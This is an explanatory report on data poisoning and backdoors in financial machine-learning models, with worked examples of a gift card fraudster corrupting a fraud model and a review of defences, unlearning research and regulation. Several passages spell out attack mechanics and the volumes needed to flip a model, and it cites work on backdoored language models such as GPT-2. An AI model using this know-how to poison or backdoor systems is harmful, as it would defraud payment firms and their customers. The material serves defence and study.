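A provenance record shows where a piece of training data came from. For a payment, it might list the account, card, device and time, who set the fraud label, and any later changes. If three cards made most of the recent gift card purchases, the bank can see this and limit how many of those purchases it uses to train the next model.

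The limit has to apply to the right group of records. In the gift card example, the fraudster's 600 purchases are only 0.01% of six million payments, so a cap on each card's share of the total would hardly matter. If the company instead uses at most two records per card for each type of payment, a fraudster with three cards contributes only six purchases. The predicted fraud rate for that type then falls only from 67% to 65%, so the company keeps blocking those payments. To get the rate below 50%, the fraudster would need 101 purchases on at least 51 cards. Buying and reselling the gift cards would cost about $500, so finding 51 usable cards is probably harder than covering the cost.

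This applies a result from Kloft and Laskov, who showed that outside constraints can put a strict upper bound on what a poisoner gains. The bound holds only if the company counts attackers correctly, and Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that one attacker may pose as many users. A company can group cards that share a device or delivery address, but families and offices share these too.

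Caps also throw away useful data. A business that buys gift cards for its staff is a real customer, and a thief who uses one stolen card ten times provides ten examples of fraud. The company could exempt confirmed fraud from the cap, but then an attacker could file false disputes to make honest purchases look fraudulent.

Trading firms can't use this defence in the same way, because the public data feed doesn't identify traders. They can limit the weight of any one day or share, which would make it less useful to manipulate a thinly traded share for an afternoon, but the model then also learns less from genuine market shocks.

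Provenance records are more effective against insiders. If a firm stores a digital fingerprint of each record when it arrives, a record whose label or date is later changed will no longer match its fingerprint. This check would expose the label swapping in Gallagher and colleagues' experiment, provided the intruder couldn't also rewrite the fingerprints. It wouldn't detect a record that was already false when it arrived.

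### Statistics that a few bad records can't move

Seven payments of $80, $90, $95, $100, $105, $110 and $120 have an average and a median of $100. If an attacker adds two payments of $300, the average rises to about $144, but the median rises only to $105.

The same applies to measures of spread, which detectors use to decide what counts as unusual. The standard deviation of these payments rises from $13 to $89. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation,

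MAD = 1.486 × median of |x_i − median(x)|

which rises only from $15 to $22. (The factor of 1.486 makes it match the standard deviation on bell-shaped data.) A detector that accepted anything within two standard deviations of the average would now accept a $300 payment. One based on the median and the MAD would not.

ANTIDOTE applies this idea to the traffic detector that the Boiling Frog attack defeated. The original detector learns the patterns that explain most of the variance in traffic, so large swings on one route can distort those patterns. Rubinstein and colleagues chose the patterns by median absolute deviation instead of variance and centred the data on a form of median. They also replaced the alarm threshold, because the old formula badly underestimated the spread of the new detector's errors.

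Rubinstein and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of information. The strongest knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. By raising average traffic by 10%, this attacker increased the share of floods that the original detector missed about tenfold, to 38%. When the attacker raised traffic by about 30%, the original detector missed over 90% of floods. The researchers report that poisoning had little effect on the robust detector, and that it performed about as well as the original when nobody was attacking. In one illustration with 35% poisoning, the original detector's main pattern swung sharply towards the attacked route, while the robust detector's pattern moved much less.

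This is encouraging for bank monitors that track totals and averages, but robust statistics fit fraud detection less well. Fraud is rare, so a filter that discards rare, odd-looking records may discard the frauds the model is supposed to learn. Poisoned records may not look odd, since each of the fraudster's gift card purchases is an ordinary payment. The median also stops working as a defense once the attacker supplies more than half the relevant records, and in the gift card example the fraudster supplied two thirds.

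### Waiting before using new data

A company can hold new records back from training until it has had time to find out whether they're genuine. This helps most when the attacker uses other people's accounts, as in Paladini and colleagues' simulation, because the victims can complain. If complaints arrived as quickly as they did at Ant International, waiting 90 days instead of 30 would cut the share of eventually reported frauds that are still mislabeled from about a third to 6%.

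A delay also gives other defences more data, as Wang and Feizi note. Ten gift card purchases in a week may look like chance, but several hundred over three months form a cluster that an investigator can examine.

Waiting leaves the model less up to date. A company can reduce this problem by training on confirmed fraud immediately and waiting only before it treats an undisputed payment as honest. Its newest records would then all be frauds, so it has to correct for the imbalance. False disputes would also become more powerful, because they would enter the data without the delay.

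Waiting for labels to become final does little against a fraudster who uses their own cards, and it doesn't improve a price forecaster's labels, which are final within minutes. A lender might have to wait years for final labels.

### Testing the new model on protected data

Testing on records kept out of training can favor the poisoned model if those records come from the same poisoned stream. Suppose the gift card company sets aside a random fifth of its data. The test set then contains about 180 night-time gift card purchases from new devices, including 40 frauds, 20 honest purchases and 120 purchases by the attacker. The old model flags all 180 as fraud and is wrong about 140 of them. The poisoned model is wrong about only 40 because it passes every purchase, so it looks clearly better on this type of payment.

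A protected test set avoids this, because its records predate the attack or have labels that investigators checked independently. Suppose it covers one clean month, with a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. About 50 of the payments are of the gift card type, and 33 of those are fraudulent. The old model catches all 33 and the poisoned one catches none, so the overall share of fraud caught falls by 3.3 percentage points. The benefit of retraining was slightly larger than this in the Coinbase test, and a similar benefit could easily hide the drop.

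The company therefore needs to compare the models separately on each type of payment. With thousands of types, some will look worse by chance, and staff will have to check them. Comparing the new model with versions from six and twelve months ago also helps, because a change too small to notice from month to month may be obvious over a year. The fixed reference exposed the attack on the average payment for the same reason. Gallagher and colleagues' attack showed that accuracy alone isn't enough for these comparisons.

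Protected data go out of date. A model that has correctly learned this year's fraud may do worse on last year's, so a company that automatically rejected any model with a lower score could keep an obsolete one. The company can refresh the protected data with randomly chosen cases that investigators review, but a small random sample will contain few examples of any rare type of fraud.

Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If the cents in payment amounts were evenly spread, only one fraud in 100 would end in 37 cents. A test set with 33 gift card frauds would have a 72% chance of containing no triggered fraud. If it contained one, the company would see a single missed fraud, which would hardly seem suspicious.

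### Searching for triggers

Because ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, researchers have looked for other signs of a backdoor. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing defences from classification to forecasting and found that most barely helped. They assume an attacker who can edit the stored training data but doesn't control training. By default, the attacker poisons 3% of time steps in 30% of the series, as in Lin and colleagues' attack. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target pattern or which series the attacker chose.

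Some older defences discard training examples that look suspicious. A forecasting example contains all the series at once, so it looks clean when most of them are clean. Other defences rely on poisoned images being unusually easy to learn, but in forecasting, the errors on poisoned and clean examples became similar within a few passes through the data.

Checking inputs once the model was in use did little better. The best of three detectors scored 0.551 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Checking 200 inputs from the road traffic data took between 10 and 278 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone. That would be too slow for a trading model that has to act within seconds.

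Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, TimeGuard, assesses each series separately and trains only on the stretches that seem reliable. It first trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. Backdoors teach a rule from past to future, so poisoned stretches tend to be harder to reconstruct in reverse. A second test looks for stretches that closely resemble many others, since an attacker who repeats a trigger and a target produces near-copies. TimeGuard starts training on stretches that pass both tests, then gradually adds others that are easy to predict but not too similar to the remaining suspicious data. It never trains on more than half of each series at a time.

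A theoretical result explains why poisoned examples might cluster. For a simplified forecaster that averages the outcomes of similar past examples, Nguyen and colleagues proved that

miss ≤ N_c·M·ε / (N_p·exp(−γσ²)) + L·σ

The miss is the distance between the forecast on a triggered input and the attacker's target. N_c and N_p are the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, ε is the similarity of the closest clean example, and M is the greatest distance between a clean outcome and the target. The constants γ and L describe how quickly similarity and the target change with the input, and σ measures how far the poisoned examples lie from the triggered input. Both terms in the formula grow with σ, so the attacker is guaranteed a smaller miss when the poisoned examples are clustered tightly around the triggered input. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the miss, so it doesn't prove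 that an attack with scattered examples will fail.

The table shows the results against Lin and colleagues' attack, averaged over three types of forecasting model. A good defence keeps the ordinary error low and the gap from the attacker's pattern large.

| Data | Defence | Ordinary error | Gap from the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Road traffic | Best older defence | 19.0 | 22.4 |
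| Road traffic | TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Weather | None | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Weather | Best older defence | 11.7 | 56.4 |
| Weather | TimeGuard | 10.7 | 66.5 |
| Electricity transformers | None | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Electricity transformers | Best older defence | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| Electricity transformers | TimeGuard | 1.27 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard clearly did best on the traffic data. On the transformer data, it was hardly better than the older defence overall and did worse on one of the three model types, and the ordinary error rose by 14%. In the older defence, the defender plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, which requires some data known to be clean. The test also supplied the trigger's length, which a real defender wouldn't know. TimeGuard needs neither the clean data nor the trigger's length, but it took about 1.6 times as long to train as an undefended model.

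A forecast can be far from both the attacker's pattern and the truth, so a large gap doesn't mean the forecast was right. With a simpler attack on the weather data, TimeGuard raised the gap from 15 to 178, while the ordinary error stayed near 11. The trigger may still have disturbed those forecasts, even though it no longer produced the result the attacker wanted.

An attacker who knew how TimeGuard works did somewhat better against it. Nguyen and colleagues designed poisoned data that was less repetitive and easier to reconstruct backwards. On the traffic data, this reduced the gap under TimeGuard from 39.3 to 30.6, which was still twice the gap without a defence.

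The similarity test could flag clean market data as poisoned, because markets have real recurring patterns, such as heavy trading near the close. A forecaster needs to learn these patterns, so discarding them could be expensive for a trading firm. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned and clean examples can be hard to tell apart when the attacker copies common patterns.

### Voting across time periods

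All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given result. Most such proofs assume a limit on the number of poisoned records, which is hard to guarantee for a company that lets anyone make payments. Wang and Feizi instead limit an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is how long it lasted. If a model is trained on data up to the end of December, an attack from the start of January to the end of March that year has an earliness of 12 months and a duration of three months.

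Their defence trains a separate model on each period and lets the latest models vote. Suppose a payment company keeps 12 monthly fraud models, each trained from scratch on a single month's data, and blocks a payment if at least seven vote to block it. One stolen-card payment gets ten votes to block. An attacker who began three months ago could have corrupted only the three latest models. Even if all three switch to "pass", seven votes to block remain. An attacker who began four months ago could reduce the votes to block to six, and the payment would pass. The company can therefore guarantee this decision against any attack that began within the last three months, no matter how many records the attacker added.

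The guarantee weakens if the models share data. If each one trained on the latest three months instead of one, a single poisoned month would enter three models. In general, an attack lasting d months can reach d + n − 1 models, where n is the number of months each model trains on. The vote above can tolerate three poisoned models, so with n = 3 it could withstand only one month of past poisoning instead of three.

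The delay that protects the company from poisoned data also slows its response to new fraud. The table compares a poisoning attack that targets a type of fraud all 12 models recognise with the arrival of a new type that only models trained afterwards recognise.

| Months since the attack or the new fraud began | Fewest votes to block the old fraud under attack | Votes to block the new fraud |
|---|---|---|
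| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |

The attacker needs six months of poisoning to get the old fraud through, and the company takes seven months to start blocking the new fraud. Keeping only three models and requiring two votes would let the company block new fraud after two months, but two months of poisoning would then be enough to get the old fraud through.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over 71 months. The models assigned each headline to one of 41 news categories. When 24 models voted, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of predictions were guaranteed to withstand attacks that had begun 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54% achieved by a single model trained on the latest month.

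That small average loss may not apply to every kind of decision. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on 12 months of data instead of one, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news, which changes quickly, but rose from 52% to 62% on travel, which changes slowly. A payment company might keep many votes for stable kinds of fraud and fewer for kinds that change every month.

The running costs are modest. The company trains one new model a month, which it might have done anyway, but it has to keep the old ones and run 12 models on every payment. Sharing most of a network between the models would save computing, but a backdoor in the shared part could then affect every vote. Starting each month's model from the previous one would also break the guarantee, because a backdoor could carry over into later models.

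The proof also assumes that attackers can't choose the dates on their records. That is reasonable for card payments, because the company's own systems record the time, but it wouldn't hold against an insider like the one who altered application dates at LendingClub. Fraud labels also arrive late, so a model trained as soon as the month ends would miss many of that month's frauds. The company would have to wait before training each voter, which would make the vote even slower.

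The proof shows only that an attack within the limits couldn't have changed the vote, so a guaranteed decision can still be wrong. The proof can also be useful afterwards, because the margin of an old decision shows how early an attack must have begun to have affected it.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

A voting guarantee limits when the attacker can act, but some models learn from every record as it arrives, and the attacker may adjust each new record to the model's current state. Fixed limits on what the model accepts help here. Take the average payment of $100 again, and suppose the detector never accepts anything above $150, however far its average moves. An attacker who supplies 5% of new records can then raise the expected average to at most

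0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $150 = $102.50

This is only slightly below the $102.63 that the attacker could reach when the limit moved with the average. If the attacker supplies 75% of new records, however, the fixed limit keeps the average to $137.50, compared with $250 under the moving limit.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extended this kind of guarantee to more complicated learners. Each new record is poisoned with probability ε. The attacker sees the model's parameters θ and can choose any record z from a permitted set. The defender looks for a function λ(θ) and a number c such that, for every θ and every permitted z,

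damage(θ) + expected λ(θ_next) − λ(θ) ≤ c

If this holds, the attacker's average damage can't exceed c in the long run, because the rises and falls in λ cancel out over time. The proof doesn't require the defender to guess the attacker's strategy.

Calculating a useful c is difficult. Bose and colleagues did so for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. They tested the classifiers on images and on people's ratings of AI-written answers. When 1 to 5% of the image data was poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit. They also used the limits to choose how quickly each model should learn and how strongly to penalise large parameters, since poor choices left some models much easier to attack.

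Their proofs assume that honest data always come from the same distribution. A bank retrains because that distribution changes, so the guarantee doesn't address the main difficulty, which is telling poisoning from drift. The guarantee also requires a trustworthy estimate of ε for the records relevant to the decision, not just for all payments.

Newer work covers neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, calculates a range that must contain the trained model's parameters, however an attacker changes the data within a set limit. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) looks for the exact worst case instead of an outer bound, using an optimisation method that can handle yes-or-no choices. Such exact methods usually become impractical as models grow, so they may suit a small credit model better than a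 large fraud network.

### Which defences have faced financial data?

The main experiments on these defences used no data on payments, loans or share prices. ANTIDOTE used network traffic, and TimeGuard's main tests used road traffic, weather and electricity data. Wang and Feizi used headlines, and Bose and colleagues used images, ratings and synthetic data.

The closest financial tests, both described earlier, are the noise Chen and colleagues added in their credit-scoring experiment and Nehemya and colleagues' retraining on altered prices. Both made the attack less successful but caused other mistakes by the model, and neither test involved a customer poisoning a bank's data.

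Contribution limits, delayed data and protected test sets are simpler than the certified methods, and a payment company could try them on its own history. It could add the fraudster's purchases to past records, retrain month by month, and count how many cards and purchases the attacker needs under each defence. Real records would also include drift that the attacker didn't cause, which the multi-week ANTIDOTE test and Bose and colleagues' proofs left out. Wang and Feizi did include real drift and monthly updates in their work on headlines, but they calculated how an attacker could change the votes without running an attack.

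## Can manipulation be removed after it is found, and what do supervisors require?

Suppose a payment company discovers at the end of month nine that a fraudster has been poisoning its fraud model since month two. Each month, the fraudster has bought 100 gift cards at night from new devices and disputed none of the purchases. As in the earlier gradual attack, a predicted fraud rate above 50% triggers a phone check, which the fraudster can pass. The company retrains the model from scratch every month on six months of data. Excluding any stolen-card payments by the fraudster, the latest training set contains 900 purchases of this type, of which 200 are frauds, 100 are honest and 600 are the fraudster's. The model therefore predicts a fraud rate of 22% instead of 67%, so these purchases no longer trigger the check.

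Closing the fraudster's accounts doesn't restore the check immediately, because only a sixth of the 600 purchases leave the data each month. The predicted rate rises to 25% in month ten and 50% in month 14, but doesn't return to 67% until month 15. The company has four ways to act sooner.

| Remedy | What the company needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the model from month one | The stored model, the code that prepares its inputs and the date the attack began | Poisoned inputs, and no knowledge of eight months of new fraud |
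| Delete the poison and retrain from scratch | Dated records and a nearly complete list of the bad ones | The effect of any poison missing from the list |
| Continue training on clean data | The current model and enough clean records | Part of the effect, especially if the trigger is rare |
| Machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records | The current model and, for most methods, a list of bad records | Anything from very little to nearly all of the effect |

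### Going back to an old model

If the company kept the model from the end of month one, the last one trained before the attack, switching back could take minutes. But that model wasn't trained on the past eight months of new fraud, and in the Coinbase test described earlier, a model that was never retrained caught 4.1 percentage points less fraud over nine weeks. The company could limit the drop in detection by using the old model only for gift cards, as long as it's confident that the fraudster poisoned nothing else.

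Rolling back to an earlier model also requires knowing when the attack began. Investigators work backwards from the purchases they can link to the fraudster, and the earliest one they find may not be the first. If the fraudster used other cards before month two, the month-one model is poisoned too. An older model is more likely to be clean, but it's even further out of date.

### Deleting the bad records

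Retraining from scratch works well only if the company finds nearly all the poison. If it identifies 480 of the 600 poisoned purchases, or 80%, the next model trains on 420 purchases, 200 of them fraudulent. The predicted fraud rate is 48%, so the check stays off. The company has to find at least 501 of the poisoned purchases to turn the check back on.

Experiments on other kinds of data have run into the same problem. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records wasn't enough to remove the harm. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that in a backdoor attack, the unidentified poisoned records put the trigger back into the retrained model.

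Deleting too much data causes different mistakes. If the company removed every undisputed purchase of this type, it would also lose the 100 honest ones. Only frauds would remain, and the model would learn a fraud rate of 100% for this type.

A safer option is to discard all records of this type since month two, including the frauds, and replace them with records from the six months before the attack. This restores the 67% rate without anyone identifying the bad purchases. However, it works only if the company kept those older records, and the new model learns nothing from eight months of gift card fraud.

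### Poison in features and other models

Even a clean model makes bad decisions if its inputs are still poisoned. Suppose one input is the share of similar purchases that turned out to be fraudulent over the past 90 days. If the fraudster's purchases have pushed it down from 67% to 22%, the restored model would rate similar purchases as less risky than they are. The company has to recalculate its inputs after deleting the bad records. Without recalculation, those records would drop out of a 90-day figure within three months, but they would remain in a count covering a customer's whole history.

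Other models may have learned from the poisoned one. The company might use its fraud scores to set customers' spending limits, or train a smaller, faster model to copy its decisions. These models can inherit the mistake without using a gift card record.

To repair the models that use the fraud model's scores, the company first has to fix the fraud model, then rescore the payments made since month two, and then retrain the other models. If it retrained the spending-limit model first, that model would learn from the false scores again. These steps can't repair all the damage. For example, if a poisoned model refused applicants, the company has no record of whether they would have repaid.

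### Can a model forget chosen records?

Researchers developed machine unlearning largely in response to privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data. A company that already rebuilds a small fraud model every month has little need for unlearning, which is more attractive for an expensive base network like Ant International's.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining from scratch.

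In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on 50,000 clean pictures and 1,250 poisoned ones designed to reduce its accuracy. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after different attempts to repair it.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training without the poison | 86.7% |
| Train a copy to imitate the model on good records and differ from it on bad ones (SCRUB) | 84.2% |
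| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from fresh parameters | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training on the poisoned records (gradient ascent) | 10%, the same as guessing |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training, the simplest method, recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. This supports the view that training on clean data can undo poisoning, at least when the attack only makes a model worse overall. The paper describes SCRUB as failing completely against this kind of attack, but its figures show that SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

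Continued training did much worse against more narrowly targeted attacks. It typically failed when the poison made the classifier mislabel particular images chosen by the attacker while its ordinary accuracy stayed high. The attack had initially worked on only about 30% of the chosen images, so the evidence on removing it comes from a fairly small set. None of the methods tested removed a backdoor from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained to judge film reviews. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted poison from the image classifier but reduced its accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

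Pawelczyk and colleagues also looked for traces of poison that did no visible harm. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training images and calculated, for each one,

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the added noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the direction in which changing the image would most increase the model's error. If the model has forgotten the noise, I should average zero. In one example, an unlearning method reduced the size of this average only from 0.346 to 0.234, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Such a trace wouldn't cost a bank money, but a standard privacy test had suggested that most of the methods worked. A firm that relied on that test could wrongly conclude that it had removed an attack.

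The researchers suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more training. The poison may also move the parameters in directions that clean data barely affect. The researchers demonstrated this second effect with synthetic data in which only 50 of 1,000 features varied much. Clean records therefore gave the model almost no information about the other 950, and training on them hardly corrected the poisoned parameters. A trigger that no legitimate payment contains causes the same difficulty. But the researchers designed the data so that most features would barely vary, so the test is only weak evidence that the second reason explains the failures in large networks.

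### Later methods and partial lists

Other researchers have had more success against simpler attacks. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the parameters that matter much more for the records identified as bad than for the rest of the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a backdoor triggered by a simple pattern in an image, even when only 10% of the poisoned records had been identified. Schoepf and Foster improved the method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

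Pawelczyk and colleagues answer that SSD failed against their attacks even with a complete list of the poisoned examples, which they suggest was because their attacks were more adversarial. A customer who can't see a bank's model may have to use a simple trigger, such as a price ending in 37 cents. Unlearning might therefore work better against customers' attacks than Pawelczyk's results suggest, but these experiments used images and text, so the idea still needs testing on payments.

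*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method for firms that no longer have their training data. The method uses a small set of corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. In tests on two image collections, with 2 to 20% of the data poisoned, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 2%. Accuracy fell by 3 to 18 percentage points, which would be a large loss for a fraud detector. Schoepf and Foster's method preserved accuracy better in some of these tests, but in two others accuracy fell from about 95% to below 20%.

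*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success depended heavily on the attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poison. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

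An attacker can even target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can craft records that slow down some unlearning methods when the owner later tries to remove those records. *Position* (June 2026) concluded that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poison. A firm that can retrain from scratch therefore has little reason to rely on unlearning.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

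The AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". A firm therefore needs a way to deal with an attack after finding it, but the article does not specify a remedy.

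Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after they go into use to prevent biased outputs from distorting later inputs, or at least to reduce that risk as far as possible. A lender that can't see some of its mistakes because it refused the loans could fall under this duty even if nobody had attacked it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses such feedback loops as a cause of changes in a model's data, under robustness to problems that can arise without an attacker.

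These duties aren't yet in force for financial models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes credit scoring. Systems already in use by then are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A lender could therefore have a strong incentive to argue that monthly retraining on new data doesn't change the design.

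The Act also leaves out most of the models discussed so far. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a copy of the high-risk list, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. It doesn't include price forecasters or models that score only companies. The other main financial use on the list is assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

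The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to clarify which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the draft includes credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages but excludes systems used only for pricing. Mondaq's reprint adds that systems for detecting money laundering would normally be excluded, unless a firm also intends to use them to assess creditworthiness.

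So the law's direct duty to deal with poisoning will cover many credit models but not most payment-fraud models, which are probably cheaper to poison.

Even for credit models, it's unclear how far the duty covers manipulation by ordinary customers. One part of Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A borrower who takes out and repays loans to mislead a model is using the lender's service as authorised. The separate wording on attacks against training data is broader, so a court could decide it covers this borrower.

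### Cybersecurity rules that don't mention poisoned models

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep backups, be able to restore their systems and report major technology incidents. These duties would help a bank recover from an intruder who changed stored fraud labels. They may offer little help against a customer who buys gift cards and doesn't dispute the charges, because that customer hasn't broken into or disrupted anything. Market-abuse law can punish a trader who manipulates prices, but it has no rules on how the victims should repair their models.

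### Guidance in the United States, Britain and Canada

US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents.

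The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The sections on development, validation and monitoring discuss data quality and limits but don't single out deliberate poisoning.

Some of its advice would still help the company in the month-nine example. The Federal Reserve recommends keeping an inventory of models, documenting them well enough to support repairs, and considering how models depend on each other or on the same data. A bank that did this could find which other models had used the poisoned fraud scores. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including the generative and agentic ones that the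 guidance leaves out.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out supervisory expectations for managing models, in the form of five principles. They apply to banks and some other firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but not to every lender or payment company.

Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management* reports that a new guideline from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, will take effect on 1 May 2027 and extend coverage from deposit-takers to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* warns that self-learning models may become widespread, and it too consists of principles and expectations.

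Other official bodies have discussed these risks without creating duties for banks. The US Treasury's March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity in finance lists data poisoning as a threat. NIST's AI risk framework is voluntary. The November 2024 report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, focused on shared suppliers, similar trading behaviour, cyber risk and weak control of models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee covered similar dangers in April 2025. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, can issue warnings and recommendations but not binding rules.

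### Does each retraining need a new validation?

None of these rules automatically treats every retraining as a new model that needs full validation. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But for a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* page says the same. The *Article 43* page predates amendments made in July 2026, so firms need to check the current text before relying on this exception.

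A backdoor could pass through this exception unnoticed. A lender might state in advance that it will retrain the model monthly and keep its accuracy within a certain range, and a backdoored model could meet both conditions. The lender also carries out the original assessment itself, because the Article 43 procedure for credit scoring doesn't involve an outside assessor.

US guidance recommends that a bank validate a model before first using it, then leaves the timing of later validation to the bank, depending on factors such as how often and how much the model changes. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority combined its expectation for models that recalibrate themselves with its expectation for model changes in general, according to *PS6/23*. It had revised the principles again by August 2026.

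Canadian firms asked how they could get approval for changes to a model that is always changing. In its *Guideline E-23* letter, OSFI answered that each institution should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has "materially changed".

How a firm measures that change could determine whether it notices slow poisoning. In the earlier version of the gift card attack, the fraudster buys 18 cards a month and the predicted fraud rate falls from 67% to 49% over six updates. Suppose the company orders a full validation whenever the rate for any type of payment moves by more than five percentage points. If it compares each model with the previous month's, the largest change is about four points, so the attack never triggers a validation. If it compares each model with the last one it fully validated, the drop reaches seven points at the second update and triggers a validation four months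 before the check disappears.
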